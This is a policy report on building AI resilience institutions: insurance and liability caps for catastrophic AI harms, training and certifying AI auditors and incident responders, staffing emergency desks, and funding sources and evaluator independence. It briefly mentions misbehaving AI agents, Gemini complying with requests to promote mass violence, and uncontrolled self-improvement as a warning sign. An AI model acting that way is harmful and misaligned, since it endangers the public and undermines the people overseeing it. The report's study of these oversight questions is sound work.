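No insurer or developer could pay for the worst AI harms. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, AIUC estimates that an AI catastrophe could do about $100 billion of direct damage. AIUC benefits if people fear such losses, but Trout cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost far more, $16 trillion in the United States alone. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* explains that once damages are large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care whether they get larger. A developer worth $500 billion loses the same amount in a $1 trillion disaster as in a $10 trillion one.

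The most common proposal is a public backstop. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes compulsory private insurance for frontier developers, an industry pool for recurring losses and federal reinsurance for extreme ones. Trout argues that governments already provide this cover for free, because they would have to help the victims of a catastrophe anyway. An explicit guarantee would let governments demand fees and safety measures in return. But if the fee is too low, taxpayers subsidise the risk, and governments know no better than insurers what the right fee is.

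Another answer is to cap a developer's liability. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends copying nuclear law, with strict liability that falls only on the developer, a limit on the amount, and compulsory insurance. A cap gives insurers a fixed sum to prepare for, and strict liability spares them years of argument about who was to blame. But a $10 billion cap makes the incentive problem worse, since the developer loses its financial reason to prevent further losses at $10 billion instead of at bankruptcy. The cap makes sense only if the insurer, with its own $10 billion at stake, forces the developer to be more careful than it would have been without a cap.

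Investors outside the insurance industry could supply some of the money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest in normal years and lose their money if a disaster happens. The buyers would want to be paid for the risk, so at the 5% assumed earlier, $10 billion of bonds would still cost a developer about $500 million a year.

Noema's own solution is punitive damages, which courts add to the cost of the actual harm. If an accident kills two people and could easily have killed a million, the court could make the developer pay for the larger risk while it still has the money. This works only if a smaller accident comes first and a jury can judge how close it came to catastrophe.

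None of these arrangements could undo an engineered pandemic, so for such risks they are useful only if they help with prevention. Compulsory insurance could help if developers had to stop when nobody would insure them. Insurers would then decide who may train a frontier model based on what they might have to pay, which a cap or a bankruptcy could make far smaller than the harm. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have regulators require tests, audits and incident reports directly. Their approach is the better starting point for harms that nobody could pay for, and insurers could use the test results and reports to price smaller losses.

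## Training and certifying the workforce

A law that requires AI audits, tests and incident reports is of little use without people who can do the work. Employers also need a way to tell who is competent. Doctors and lawyers dealt with both problems by forming professions, and cybersecurity workers have partly done the same.

### What makes a profession

Sociologists usually look for four things in a profession: a body of knowledge, control over who may enter, a code of conduct, and jurisdiction (a recognised claim to deal with a certain kind of problem). In *The system of professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott argued that professions compete for jurisdiction. Psychotherapists, for instance, took over some of the clergy's work.

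Abbott thought knowledge mattered most to a profession. Beauticians can get licences and estate agents can write a code of ethics, but he believed only an occupation with abstract knowledge could redefine its problems and take on new ones. *The professions as an object of study* (2008) quotes his example of medicine, which had recently taken on alcoholism and obesity.

Cybersecurity has a body of knowledge that applies to both conventional computer systems and AI. Someone who understands how computers decide which users to trust can apply that knowledge to a bank's server or an AI agent's passwords. The field has little control over who enters it, because anyone can call themselves a security consultant. Certifying bodies can withdraw a certificate from someone who breaks their code of conduct, but that person can usually keep working without it.

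It is fairly settled which profession handles break-ins by human hackers, but not which should handle AI. After the Medicare breach in Australia, security staff claimed the problem as theirs before the country's AI specialists knew about it. Cybersecurity organisations are also making broader claims. Poireault (2026) reports in *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* that ISC2, a nonprofit that certifies security professionals, wants to map careers in AI security as a "vendor-neutral convener". ISC2 may not sell security software, but it sells certificates, so it would benefit if AI security became a branch of cybersecurity.

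### Why the United States held back in 2013

The National Research Council's *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?* (2013) recommended against turning the whole field of cybersecurity into a formal profession in the United States. Technologies and threats were changing too quickly for fixed requirements, and the jobs were too varied for one standard. Employers also couldn't find enough workers, so any new barrier to entry would have made the shortage worse.

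Licences raise a much higher barrier than certificates, because an employer can still hire someone without a certificate. The National Research Council thought it might be better to encourage some professional standards than to require them, at least while workers were scarce.

It proposed two tests for deciding when an occupation is ready:

1. The occupation is well defined. It has stable skills and responsibilities, clear boundaries, a career ladder and agreed ethical standards.
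2. There is credible evidence that something is wrong with the current workforce, such as missing skills or a lack of accountability.

Even then, the benefits have to outweigh the drawbacks. A standard can be out of date by the time people agree on it, or discourage workers from learning anything it leaves out. It can also make employers too confident about whom to hire. Suppose that 20 of 100 applicants can do a job, and that an exam passes 90% of those who can and 20% of those who can't. Then 18 applicants who can do the job pass, along with 16 who can't. Hiring only from this group improves an employer's odds, but nearly half the people in it still can't do the job.

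Security Magazine's *Cyber Security Not Ready for Professionalization Standards* (2013) reports on a study that identified one specialism as possibly mature enough for such standards. This was digital forensics, which recovers evidence from computers and needs relatively stable skills. The article also mentions that standards could screen out self-taught hackers, who include some of the most skilled experts.

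### Are the AI jobs ready?

AI auditors partly pass the first test. Checking whether a developer followed its own safety framework, as Illinois will require, resembles other compliance work, and its methods should change slowly. Methods for checking what a model can do are much less settled. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed publications on audits of whole AI systems and found that more than half did not specify a role for the auditor and that fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. About two-thirds of the publications were concepts or proposals, so the figures are better evidence about a young research field than about working auditors.

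Another difficulty is the range of skills that auditing requires. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) lists AI, statistics, software engineering, business processes, corporate governance and law, among others. Few people will know all of these well, so it makes more sense to certify specialists and check that each audit team has the right mix. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends something similar for audits of frontier developers, with certificates at several levels and endorsements for specialisms. People without a certificate could still do limited tasks such as technical analysis, which would let them learn on the job.

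The case for certifying auditors is therefore reasonable, but it would be too early to require a licence. So few people understand frontier models that excluding even ten good auditors could seriously reduce the number available.

Incident responders are closer to ready. They have had written expectations for teams since 1998 and a widely used European course since 2002. Whatever caused the emergency, much of the job is keeping a log, preserving the evidence, contacting the right people and containing the damage. The AI part is new, since the US government published its playbook on misbehaving AI agents only in October 2026.

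It is less clear that better-qualified responders would have prevented past failures. Services Australia, for example, did not check its inbox often enough, and certifying staff would not have changed that. It makes sense to add an AI module to existing courses rather than create a separate profession.

Model evaluators are the least ready for certification. An evaluator who learned to test chatbots in 2023 would not have learned to investigate 1,200 agents passing each other messages. The job's boundaries are also unclear, because the same person may train models one year and evaluate them the next. Current practice has real weaknesses, one of which is that nobody can compare test results. A common reporting format can fix that without certifying anyone.

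### How cybersecurity trained its people

Cybersecurity relied heavily on private certificates. ISC2's best-known certificate, the CISSP, dates from 1994 and normally requires five years of relevant work as well as an exam. ISACA's *Artificial Intelligence and Entry-Level Cybersecurity Jobs* says that most certifying bodies require experience. This makes a certificate more informative, but newcomers may need one to get the job that would give them the required experience. In the mid-2000s the US Defense Department began requiring approved certificates for many of its security jobs, so the certificates worked rather like licences there.

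In 1999 the National Security Agency recognised seven universities, including Purdue, as centres of excellence in security education. The scheme has since grown to several hundred colleges and universities.

The CyberCorps scholarship, which also began around that time, brings graduates into government. It pays a student's fees and living costs, and the student must then work for the government for about as long as the scholarship lasted. A graduate who doesn't may have to repay the money as a loan. The scheme depends on the government having jobs to offer, and in 2025 a federal hiring freeze made it hard for some graduates to find one.

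The United States also published a catalogue of cybersecurity jobs, the NICE framework, which lists the tasks, knowledge and skills for each role (52 roles in the 2017 edition). Colleges can use it to design courses for actual jobs, and employers can use it to give the same work the same name. Help Net Security's *AI can't fix cybersecurity's hiring problem* (2026) describes a survey by the SANS Institute, a training company, which found that employers were adopting NICE and its European counterpart, but that relatively few of the organisations surveyed had well-defined career paths.

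A similar catalogue for AI would be cheap to produce and easy to revise. Scholarships cost much more, but they are the only measure here that directly supplies staff to public bodies.

### The disputed workforce gap

For years ISC2 published an estimate of the global shortage of cybersecurity workers. In 2024 it counted about 5.5 million people in the field and estimated that another 4.8 million were needed, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber workforce must almost double to meet global talent need*. GovTech reports that the shortage had grown 19.1% in a year.

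Such precision is misleading, because the estimate relies partly on asking security staff how many colleagues their organisations need. If a school district employs one technician and she says it needs three, that suggests a gap of two, even if the district has no money for them and has advertised no jobs. The figure is useful as a measure of what security staff think would be adequate, but a student can't use it to find out how many vacancies there are. ISC2 also sells certificates to people who want to enter the field, so it has an interest in a large gap.

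ISC2 dropped the estimate in 2025. Its *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) explained that respondents now considered the need for critical skills more important than the need for more people. MeriTalk's *ISC2 report cyber experts say they need skills more than headcount* states that 59% reported critical or significant skills shortages on their teams.

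Part of the shortage comes from employers' lack of money, which training more graduates will not fix. ISC2 (2025) surveyed 16,029 professionals, of whom 36% reported budget cuts and 24% layoffs. A third said their organisations lacked the budget to staff security properly, and 29% said they couldn't afford people with the right skills, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Cybersecurity Skills Gaps Now Outpace Headcount Shortages, ISC2 Workforce Study Finds*.

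Anyone planning an AI workforce should therefore be suspicious of similar totals. It is better to count the jobs with committed funding and the qualified people who apply for them.

### What exists for AI

Certificates in AI auditing and governance already exist. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) offers one in AI governance, aimed largely at staff who manage AI in their own organisations. In 2025 ISACA introduced a certificate in AI auditing for people who hold an auditing qualification. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors offers training and a code of conduct.

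It is hard to know what any of these are worth. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people with experience of AI assurance, a broad term for audits, evaluations and other checks on whether AI systems deserve trust. Interviewees agreed that practitioners need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each. They also disagreed about who should issue certificates, and many suggested their own organisation.

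Experienced auditors may not bother with a certificate, because clients already know them. Groves and colleagues point out that a certificate could then become a sign of inexperience. A general certificate could also do harm if holders assumed it qualified them to approve software for a bank or hospital whose rules they didn't know. Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks for different specialisms. One interviewee suggested separate levels for newcomers and experienced practitioners.

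Britain has the most developed plan to turn AI assurance into a profession. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that the industry employs 12,500 people. It found that customers struggled to judge the quality of existing certificates, none of which came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body.

The government considered certifying or registering individuals, certifying methods, and accrediting firms. In the roadmap, certification means that people develop expertise in a subject and get a credential for it, while registration means that an authority checks the skills and experience they already have. The government chose to start with individuals because it thought the market was too young for the other two approaches. It expects the first specialism to be auditing, because auditing is relatively mature.

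Progress has been slow but visible. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads a consortium that began work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* says the consortium will initially run for one year, and its *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what the consortium should deliver in that time. *One year on* (2026), from the technology industry's trade association techUK, describes the position in September.

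| Planned in September 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Consortium to build the profession | Started in June 2026 |
| Voluntary code of ethics | In preparation, along with a process for registering practitioners |
| Framework of skills and competencies | In preparation |
| Map of the information auditors need from clients | In preparation |
| £11 million innovation fund, open from spring 2026 | Opening for applications around September |
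| Professional certification | Depends on the work above |

In December, techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* called delivery of the roadmap "well underway". That accurately describes the activity, but employers hiring AI auditors that month still had no national standard to check them against. A voluntary code also has limited force, because an auditor who breaks it can leave the register and keep any clients who don't insist on registration.

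Fellowships help train AI safety researchers and policy advisers. MATS pairs aspiring researchers with experienced mentors for several months, while the Horizon Fellowship places people with technical knowledge in American government offices and think tanks. Neither is designed to train people to answer an emergency line overnight or spend a month checking a hospital's records.

Governments also have to keep the people they hire. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and has advertised posts paying up to about £145,000, which is high for the British civil service. Frontier developers employ thousands of people and have advertised research jobs in London at well over £200,000, not counting shares. CAISI is smaller than AISI. Federal rules capped most American civil service salaries at $195,200 in 2025, when developers were advertising research jobs at more than $300,000.

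Government institutes can offer staff public service and access to several companies' models, which a developer can't. They should still expect many people to leave after a few years. A scholarship like CyberCorps would help them plan for this. If a graduate owes two years of service and takes six months to become useful, the institute gets 18 months of good work and knows when it will need a replacement.

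### Staffing one desk

An emergency desk needs someone awake at it for all 168 hours of the week. A responder with a 40-hour week works 2,080 hours a year before time off. If she has 25 days of leave, 8 public holidays, and 12 days of illness or training, she works 360 fewer hours, which leaves 1,720 a year, or about 33 a week. Since 168 divided by 33 is about 5.1, staffing one seat takes about five people, not counting managers.

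Five people would leave the seat empty for almost three hours a week. Shifts also have to overlap so that one responder can brief the next. With three shifts a day and half an hour for each handover, the desk needs another 10.5 staff hours a week. That brings the total to 5.4 people, so it has to hire six. A desk with two seats, so that one person can telephone the developer while the other cancels an agent's passwords, needs 11 people.

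AusCERT once advised that round-the-clock cover takes at least three people. That makes sense only if they can be on call from home, because three people could staff one position for about 99 hours a week, less than 60% of the time.

Small countries could share the work. Three teams in time zones eight hours apart would each cover 56 hours a week, so each would need about 1.7 people per seat. The total would still be about five, but nobody would have to work at night. The countries would have to trust each other with details of unfixed flaws, which response teams found hard in the 1990s.

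A cheaper option is to have AI specialists on call to support a national cyber agency's existing night desk. Six specialists could each be on call one week in six and work normal hours otherwise. The night staff would need clear instructions on when to wake them, because an overworked responder may not recognise that a strange login came from an AI agent.

### How much of the work AI can do

AI is already changing security jobs. *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* (Markovic, 2026) reports that security job adverts asking for AI skills doubled in the G7 countries while entry-level hiring lagged. The research came from a group led by Cisco, which sells security products. *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double* (Coker, 2026) adds, from the same research, that technical jobs are becoming more strategic. But in the SANS survey, relatively few organisations said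 AI had led them to cut staff.

ISC2 (2026) asked 856 security professionals who use AI about its effects. Of these, 56% said it had reduced the need for entry-level roles, and 53% said it was creating new entry-level opportunities. Both can be true if the new jobs require different skills, but the survey doesn't show whether there are as many new jobs as lost ones. Nearly two-thirds of respondents spent more time than before checking AI's output. At 89% of respondents' organisations, at least one AI recommendation had led to a wrong outcome, though this is weak evidence of how often AI is wrong.

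The bigger worry is how anyone will become an expert. Junior analysts traditionally learn by triaging alerts, most of which are harmless. After seeing hundreds of ordinary logins, an analyst can recognise an odd one. If an AI system closes 380 of a desk's 400 nightly alerts and passes on the 20 hardest, the desk needs fewer juniors, and those it keeps see only cases they can't yet judge.

The desk could give trainees 20 of the closed alerts each night without telling them what the AI decided. If the AI was wrong to close 1% of these alerts, there is about an 18% chance that a night's batch includes at least one mistake, and trainees would see about six mistakes a month. They would miss some of them, and a senior analyst should review every case where a trainee and the AI disagree. This gives trainees practice and shows the desk how reliable its AI is. It also takes staff time, which managers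 who bought the AI to save money may be reluctant to provide.

Automation also reduces the number of people per desk less than it might seem. If AI does half the work, a desk with two seats may manage with one. But removing the last seat would leave software to decide alone at night whether to disconnect a hospital's network. Letting software act alone may be acceptable for cancelling one agent's password, which staff can quickly reverse, but it is much less acceptable for shutting down a ward's computers.

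In an AI emergency, the responders' own tools may run on the model causing the trouble, as happened in the Hugging Face investigation. Responders might also have to work without that model if its developer shuts it down. A desk should therefore keep a second model from another developer and occasionally run a shift without AI to see how far its staff fall behind.

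## Who builds the institutions and who pays

An emergency desk with two seats needs 11 people, and someone has to pay their salaries every year. Whoever does can also decide to stop. The money could come from government budgets, philanthropy, gifts from AI developers, compulsory levies or paying customers. Each source suits some tasks better than others and gives a different party the final say.

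### Government budgets

Governments are the obvious funders of emergency response and accident investigation, because these services protect everyone and are hard to sell to individual customers. A government can also give the bodies it funds legal powers, such as the right to demand records. In a democracy, the legislature that approves their budgets answers to voters.

Spending on the two main testing institutes has been small. AISI has had about £66 million a year. For 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute that later became CAISI.

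Government funding can also end suddenly. On 15 April 2025 MITRE, which runs the CVE list of software flaws, warned the list's board that its federal contract would run out the next day. The list had gained about 40,000 flaws in 2024, and security teams worldwide relied on it.

CISA, which pays for the world's list of flaws, extended the contract by 11 months within a day of the funding running out. It later said the problem was contract administration, not a lack of money.

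Some of the list's board members responded by setting up a foundation to find other sponsors, and in May the EU opened its own vulnerability database. Finding more sponsors for one list is better protection than creating more lists. If five governments each paid a fifth, the list could probably survive one of them leaving, whereas five separate lists could again give one flaw several names. But each government may wait for the others to pay.

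### Philanthropy

Foundations can act quickly and pay for work that politicians don't want to fund. In the first half of 2026, Founders Pledge made five grants in this field, totaling a little over $1 million. The smallest, $63,000, paid for a public dashboard where policymakers can compare test results. But a foundation can also stop funding the work the next year, and it has to explain that decision only to its donors.

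Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of AI safety research. In February 2025 it invited researchers to apply for about $40 million in technical safety grants. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, which leaves many organisations dependent on one couple's continued interest.

Some philanthropists who fund AI safety research have also invested in AI developers. Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt all invested in Anthropic in 2021. Their grants may be fair, but an evaluator that refuses money from AI companies could still depend on funders with a stake in one.

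Philanthropy suits experiments better than permanent services. In the earlier water example, an engineer shared by 20 utilities cost $200,000 a year. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, so giving all of them the same help would take 2,500 engineers and $500 million a year. The real need is smaller because the largest systems have their own staff. A foundation could spend $8 million on 20 engineers for two years and measure whether utilities installed fixes faster. If they did, taxpayers or water customers would have to pay for the rest.

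### Gifts from developers

The OpenAI Foundation is legally a charity, but its board controls OpenAI and nearly all its wealth is a stake in the company. It therefore makes more sense to count its money as coming from an AI developer than from a charity.

In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation promised a combined $25 billion for disease research and AI resilience but gave no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), its chair, Bret Taylor, set a target of investing at least $1 billion over the following year across health, jobs, resilience and community programmes.

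Zaremba wrote in June 2026 that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. Other announcements that year included $100 million for research on Alzheimer's disease, $250 million for work on the economy and $50 million for local nonprofits. A further $125 million went to health datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026). The resilience grants made up about a fifth of the total of these five sums.

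It is hard to find out who received the resilience money. Zaremba promised to publish the grants soon, but at the start of October the OpenAI Foundation home page still linked to his June essay as the latest news on resilience. By December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to a 钛媒体 news brief, *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. Those totals cover every programme, so they don't show how much had reached people working on resilience.

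OpenAI itself, as distinct from the Foundation, is funding a much smaller scheme. *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists 14 projects that will share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. Five are classed as resilience projects. The Institute for Security and Technology will work out when signs of uncontrolled self-improvement in AI should trigger a coordinated response, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative will design a way for countries to share information about AI and biological risks. Another of the five will simulate how households respond to government payments, which is resilience only in a broad sense. The average project gets about $71,000 in cash for six months, which is enough to fund a study but too little to build an institution.

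The OpenAI Foundation could afford to spend far more than the $1 billion it has planned. Its stake in OpenAI was worth $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), so the plan comes to about 0.6% of that stake. American law generally makes private foundations pay out about 5% of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation and the rule doesn't apply to it. Most of its wealth is in shares that it may not be able to sell quickly, which is a fair reason for starting slowly.

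The OpenAI Foundation's past spending also followed the company's plans rather than society's needs. The nonprofit's listed expenses fell from $51 million in 2018, when it still ran OpenAI's research, to $3.3 million in 2019, after OpenAI created its for-profit arm, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. It gave away $7.6 million in 2024.

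Anthropic's promise is even larger on paper. In *Investing in the public benefit* (18 October 2026), the company committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. At about $95 a share, the first 5% would be worth roughly $80 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*.

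The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a charity. Anthropic chose this form so that it could switch between different kinds of giving, and it ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. If the fund were a charity, the law would stop Anthropic from taking the money back for its own use. Anthropic's main example of what the fund might do is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts, and it hasn't set aside any of the money for resilience.

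Anthropic's founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the IPO price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the pledge is "voluntary, revocable" under its small print. Employees have pledged shares too, but many can't sell or give away most of their holdings until spring 2027.

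The value of all these gifts depends on the share price. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and fell 13% on the second, according to *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026). The second-day drop cut the value of the fund's roughly 847 million shares by almost $11 billion. A serious AI accident would probably make AI companies' shares fall, so the money for resilience would shrink when people needed it most.

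### Levies and fees

A levy makes developers pay without letting them choose how the money is spent. Illinois already has one to help pay for administering its audit law. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all its budget in fees from the companies it regulates, but Congress sets the budget's size, so a reactor operator can't weaken the regulator by refusing to pay.

Levies on developers are a good way to fund audits, evaluations and investigations, because developers create the need for this work. Levies are steadier than gifts, since ending one usually takes a change in the law, and the body that spends the money answers to the legislature. Their main weakness is that few companies would pay them. A regulator that got a third of its income from one developer might hesitate to shut it down, though a cash reserve would make the regulator less dependent on that income. Developers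 can also raise their prices, so the hospitals and schools that buy AI would end up paying part of the levy.

The public could instead own part of the AI companies. Sam Altman met Senator Bernie Sanders in 2026 to discuss a public wealth fund that would hold AI companies' shares, according to WBOC's *Anthropic AI Disruptions*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that Elon Musk responded to Anthropic's fund by recommending "giving the shares directly to the public". Either idea would spread the wealth, but incident responders would receive money only if someone set some aside for them.

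### Paying customers

Buyers can fund things they want for themselves, such as insurance, security software and professional certificates. This funding lasts as long as customers are satisfied, but organisations that can't afford the products go without. For example, after federal support for the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) ended in September 2025, it began charging the state and local governments that belong to it. The towns least able to pay are likely to be among the worst defended.

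A market for checking developers is growing quickly. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would work with the consulting firm Accenture on its promise to host outside evaluators. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to develop this kind of evaluation, more than seven times the OpenAI Foundation's first resilience grants. Two weeks later, Anthropic listed Accenture among the firms whose engineers it was training to deploy its models. Accenture will therefore check a supplier whose products it helps clients use, much as Enron's auditor also sold Enron other services.

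### The sums in proportion

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026 on data centres and other lasting assets, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. At that rate, they would spend $130 million in a little over an hour and a half.

| Money | Amount and date | What it covers | As a share of $725 billion |
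|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $80 billion in shares, late 2026 | Any public benefit | 11% |
| OpenAI Foundation's pledge | $25 billion, October 2025 | Health research and AI resilience, with no time frame | 3.4% |
| OpenAI Foundation's yearly plan | At least $1 billion from March 2026 | Four programmes | 0.14% |
| OpenAI Foundation's first resilience grants | Over $130 million, June 2026 | AI resilience | 0.018% |
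| AISI | About £66 million a year ($88 million) | Testing and research | 0.012% |
| Coefficient Giving's call for proposals | About $40 million, February 2025 | Technical safety research | 0.006% |
| AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum | Over $10 million, since late 2023 | Safety research and evaluations | 0.001% |
| CAISI's predecessor | Up to $10 million, 2024 | Testing and standards | 0.001% |
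| Societal Resilience Fund of Microsoft and OpenAI | $2 million, May 2024 | Teaching voters and vulnerable groups about AI | 0.0003% |

These percentages mix yearly budgets with single gifts, and the two largest sums are promises. They also leave out what developers spend on making their own models safe and what everyone spends on ordinary cybersecurity. Data centres are expensive and bring in revenue, so there is no reason to expect resilience to cost as much. But the comparison shows that the industry could afford to spend a lot more on resilience. A charge of 0.1% on the four companies' planned spending would raise $725 million a year, enough to pay for all the water engineers with $225 million left over.

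Charities could not spend $80 billion on this work quickly, because most of the organisations it would fund don't exist yet. Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, told KSL that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Smaller funding programmes do attract plenty of applicants. More than 400 people and organisations responded to OpenAI's call for proposals, and the AI Safety Fund chose 11 of more than 100 proposed projects.

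### Whether resilience shifts the burden

Developers profit from AI, while hospitals, banks and taxpayers have to protect themselves from it. Critics worry that talk of resilience makes this arrangement sound natural. The newsletter Sources took Zaremba's use of "resilience" to imply that OpenAI was comfortable presenting AI's advance as inevitable. "There is no way to align fire," Zaremba told the newsletter. But unlike fire, AI has developers who decide how to train a model and when to release it.

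Suppose a new model would earn its developer $100 million and force hospitals to spend $300 million on extra security. The developer could spend $50 million on safeguards that would cut the hospitals' costs to $100 million. Society would save $150 million overall, but the developer would be $50 million worse off, so it has no financial reason to add the safeguards. If it gave the hospitals $30 million instead, it would look generous, but the hospitals would still have to cover the remaining $270 million.

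The second part of the charge is that developers can choose their own critics. A funder can do this without threatening anyone, by paying for research on children's use of chatbots but not on whether the company should delay its next model, or by not renewing a grant. Even METR, which took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face attack, worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again.

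The OpenAI Foundation has an unusually direct conflict of interest. If an evaluator it funded found a flaw that delayed a release and OpenAI's value fell by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.7 billion on paper, almost 13 times its first resilience grants. Its board might accept that loss for the sake of its mission, but the evaluator would know how much its funder could lose.

Developers also fund political campaigns about their own regulation. Anthropic donated to Public First Action, a group that supports transparency rules for frontier developers and export controls on AI chips. The company argued that effective governance means more scrutiny of companies like itself. This may well be true, but export controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

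These objections have good answers. Even if OpenAI were perfectly careful, criminals could still attack a water utility with another company's model or one they had downloaded. Zaremba's programme also covers model safety. Refusing developers' money would leave much of the work undone, at least until governments pay more.

Critics who accept developers' money can also stay critical. FAR.AI, which found that Gemini complied with requests to promote mass violence, has received a grant from the AI Safety Fund, which Google helped to finance. Founders Pledge reports that after the finding, Google reduced Gemini's rate of compliance with such requests by over 50 percentage points. This is one encouraging case, but nobody knows how many findings grantees have withheld.

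Some object that building resilience to AI harms shifts the burden from developers to the rest of society. They are right if resilience replaces developers' own duties, but hospitals still need protection whoever caused the danger. The sensible response is to prepare hospitals and make developers pay more of the cost.

### Protecting independence

Pooling several donors' money makes it harder for any one of them to punish a critic. AISI created such a pool, the Alignment Project, for alignment research. OpenAI gave $7.5 million of the more than £27 million total, or roughly a fifth, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. OpenAI says its money does not influence which projects are selected. AISI still needs developers' consent to test their models, so it too has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

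A pooled fund protects its grantees less if the donors run it. The AI Safety Fund's money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, managed the fund at first. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the developers' own Frontier Model Forum took over, according to the forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Some of the grantees test those developers' models. Another outside manager would have been better, even if the forum chooses grantees fairly.

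Long grants let organisations plan and make it safer to publish bad news. An evaluator with 20 staff and a budget of $4 million a year might get half its money from one developer. If the grant comes up for renewal every year, ten people could lose their jobs within months of a harsh report. If the developer pays for five years in advance, it can't cut funding in retaliation until the sixth. But the developer would have to hand over $10 million at once and might then find that the evaluator does poor work, so an independent panel should be able to end the grant for fraud or serious failure.

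Grants should also be unrestricted, so that recipients can decide how to spend them. In *Supporting Communities* (2026), the OpenAI Foundation describes giving $50 million this way to 163 local nonprofits, which may use any company's AI tools or none. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Corps programme combines $10,000 grants to at least 400 organisations with free credits for Claude. Credits are useful, but an organisation that comes to depend on Claude will have to pay for it once the credits run out.

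Donors should not sit on the board that chooses the projects. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five people with no financial interest in the company, is a partial model. Anthropic designed the trust to choose a growing share of the company's board, eventually a majority. The trustees could therefore influence the Public Benefit Fund indirectly, but it would be simpler to let people like them run it. Anthropic had promised to say more about the fund's governance in the months after October. Experts cited in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* say the company's structure gives it wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society.

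These protections are all weaker than a fee set by law, because the donor can still decide not to give again. Gifts are acceptable for research, training and pilot projects. An organisation that may have to tell a developer to stop should get its money from a levy or a public budget.

### Whether anyone is in charge

An IPS Journal essay by a former chief of staff at the OECD argues that nobody is in charge when AI goes wrong. It complains that when the UN Security Council discussed AI in September 2026, many members were anxious not to intrude on the work of other UN agencies. The essay proposes an international body with its own experts and budget, compulsory risk registers and an emergency mechanism.

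There are reasons to do without a single authority. CERT/CC could not give orders to anyone, and FIRST was a voluntary association, yet together they connected incident response teams around the world. A central body can also be wrong, or lose its funding, as the CVE program nearly did. And the problems AI raises need different specialists, such as people to inspect water pumps and people to price insurance.

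But when several bodies share a job, it often doesn't get done. The White House assigned the federal AI-ISAC to three government bodies in July 2025, and a year later there was no sign that it had opened. In Australia, nobody told the AI Safety Institute about the Medicare breach. Private organisations have the same problem. According to Founders Pledge, when Anthropic released Mythos, dozens of AI safety groups each had to follow events and prepare their own response. Founders Pledge gave $301,600 to Future Matters, a nonprofit that helps about 130 organisations coordinate.

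Society can manage without one body in charge of everything, as long as one body is clearly responsible for each task. Clear responsibility would also help countries work together. According to the IPS Journal essay, the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, works because its members do roughly the same job in their own countries. Governments don't yet have matching officials for AI, so an international committee would struggle to find the right members.

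The assignments below are a judgement about what would work in a rich democracy. They follow two rules: no developer should be the only funder of a body that judges it, and no one should oversee their own work. A poorer country would need outside money for most of the public spending and could share the specialist teams with its neighbours.

| Task | Lead builder | Main payer | Overseer | Main alternative |
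|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen exposed institutions | Sector agencies, such as a state water agency | Public budgets, with a levy on developers | Public auditors | Foundations pay for pilots, then customers pay through their bills |
| Disclose flaws and share warnings | A nonprofit coordinator, working with the information sharing centres | Several governments, plus dues from large companies | A board of researchers, software makers and small users | Developers run a shared service through their own forum |
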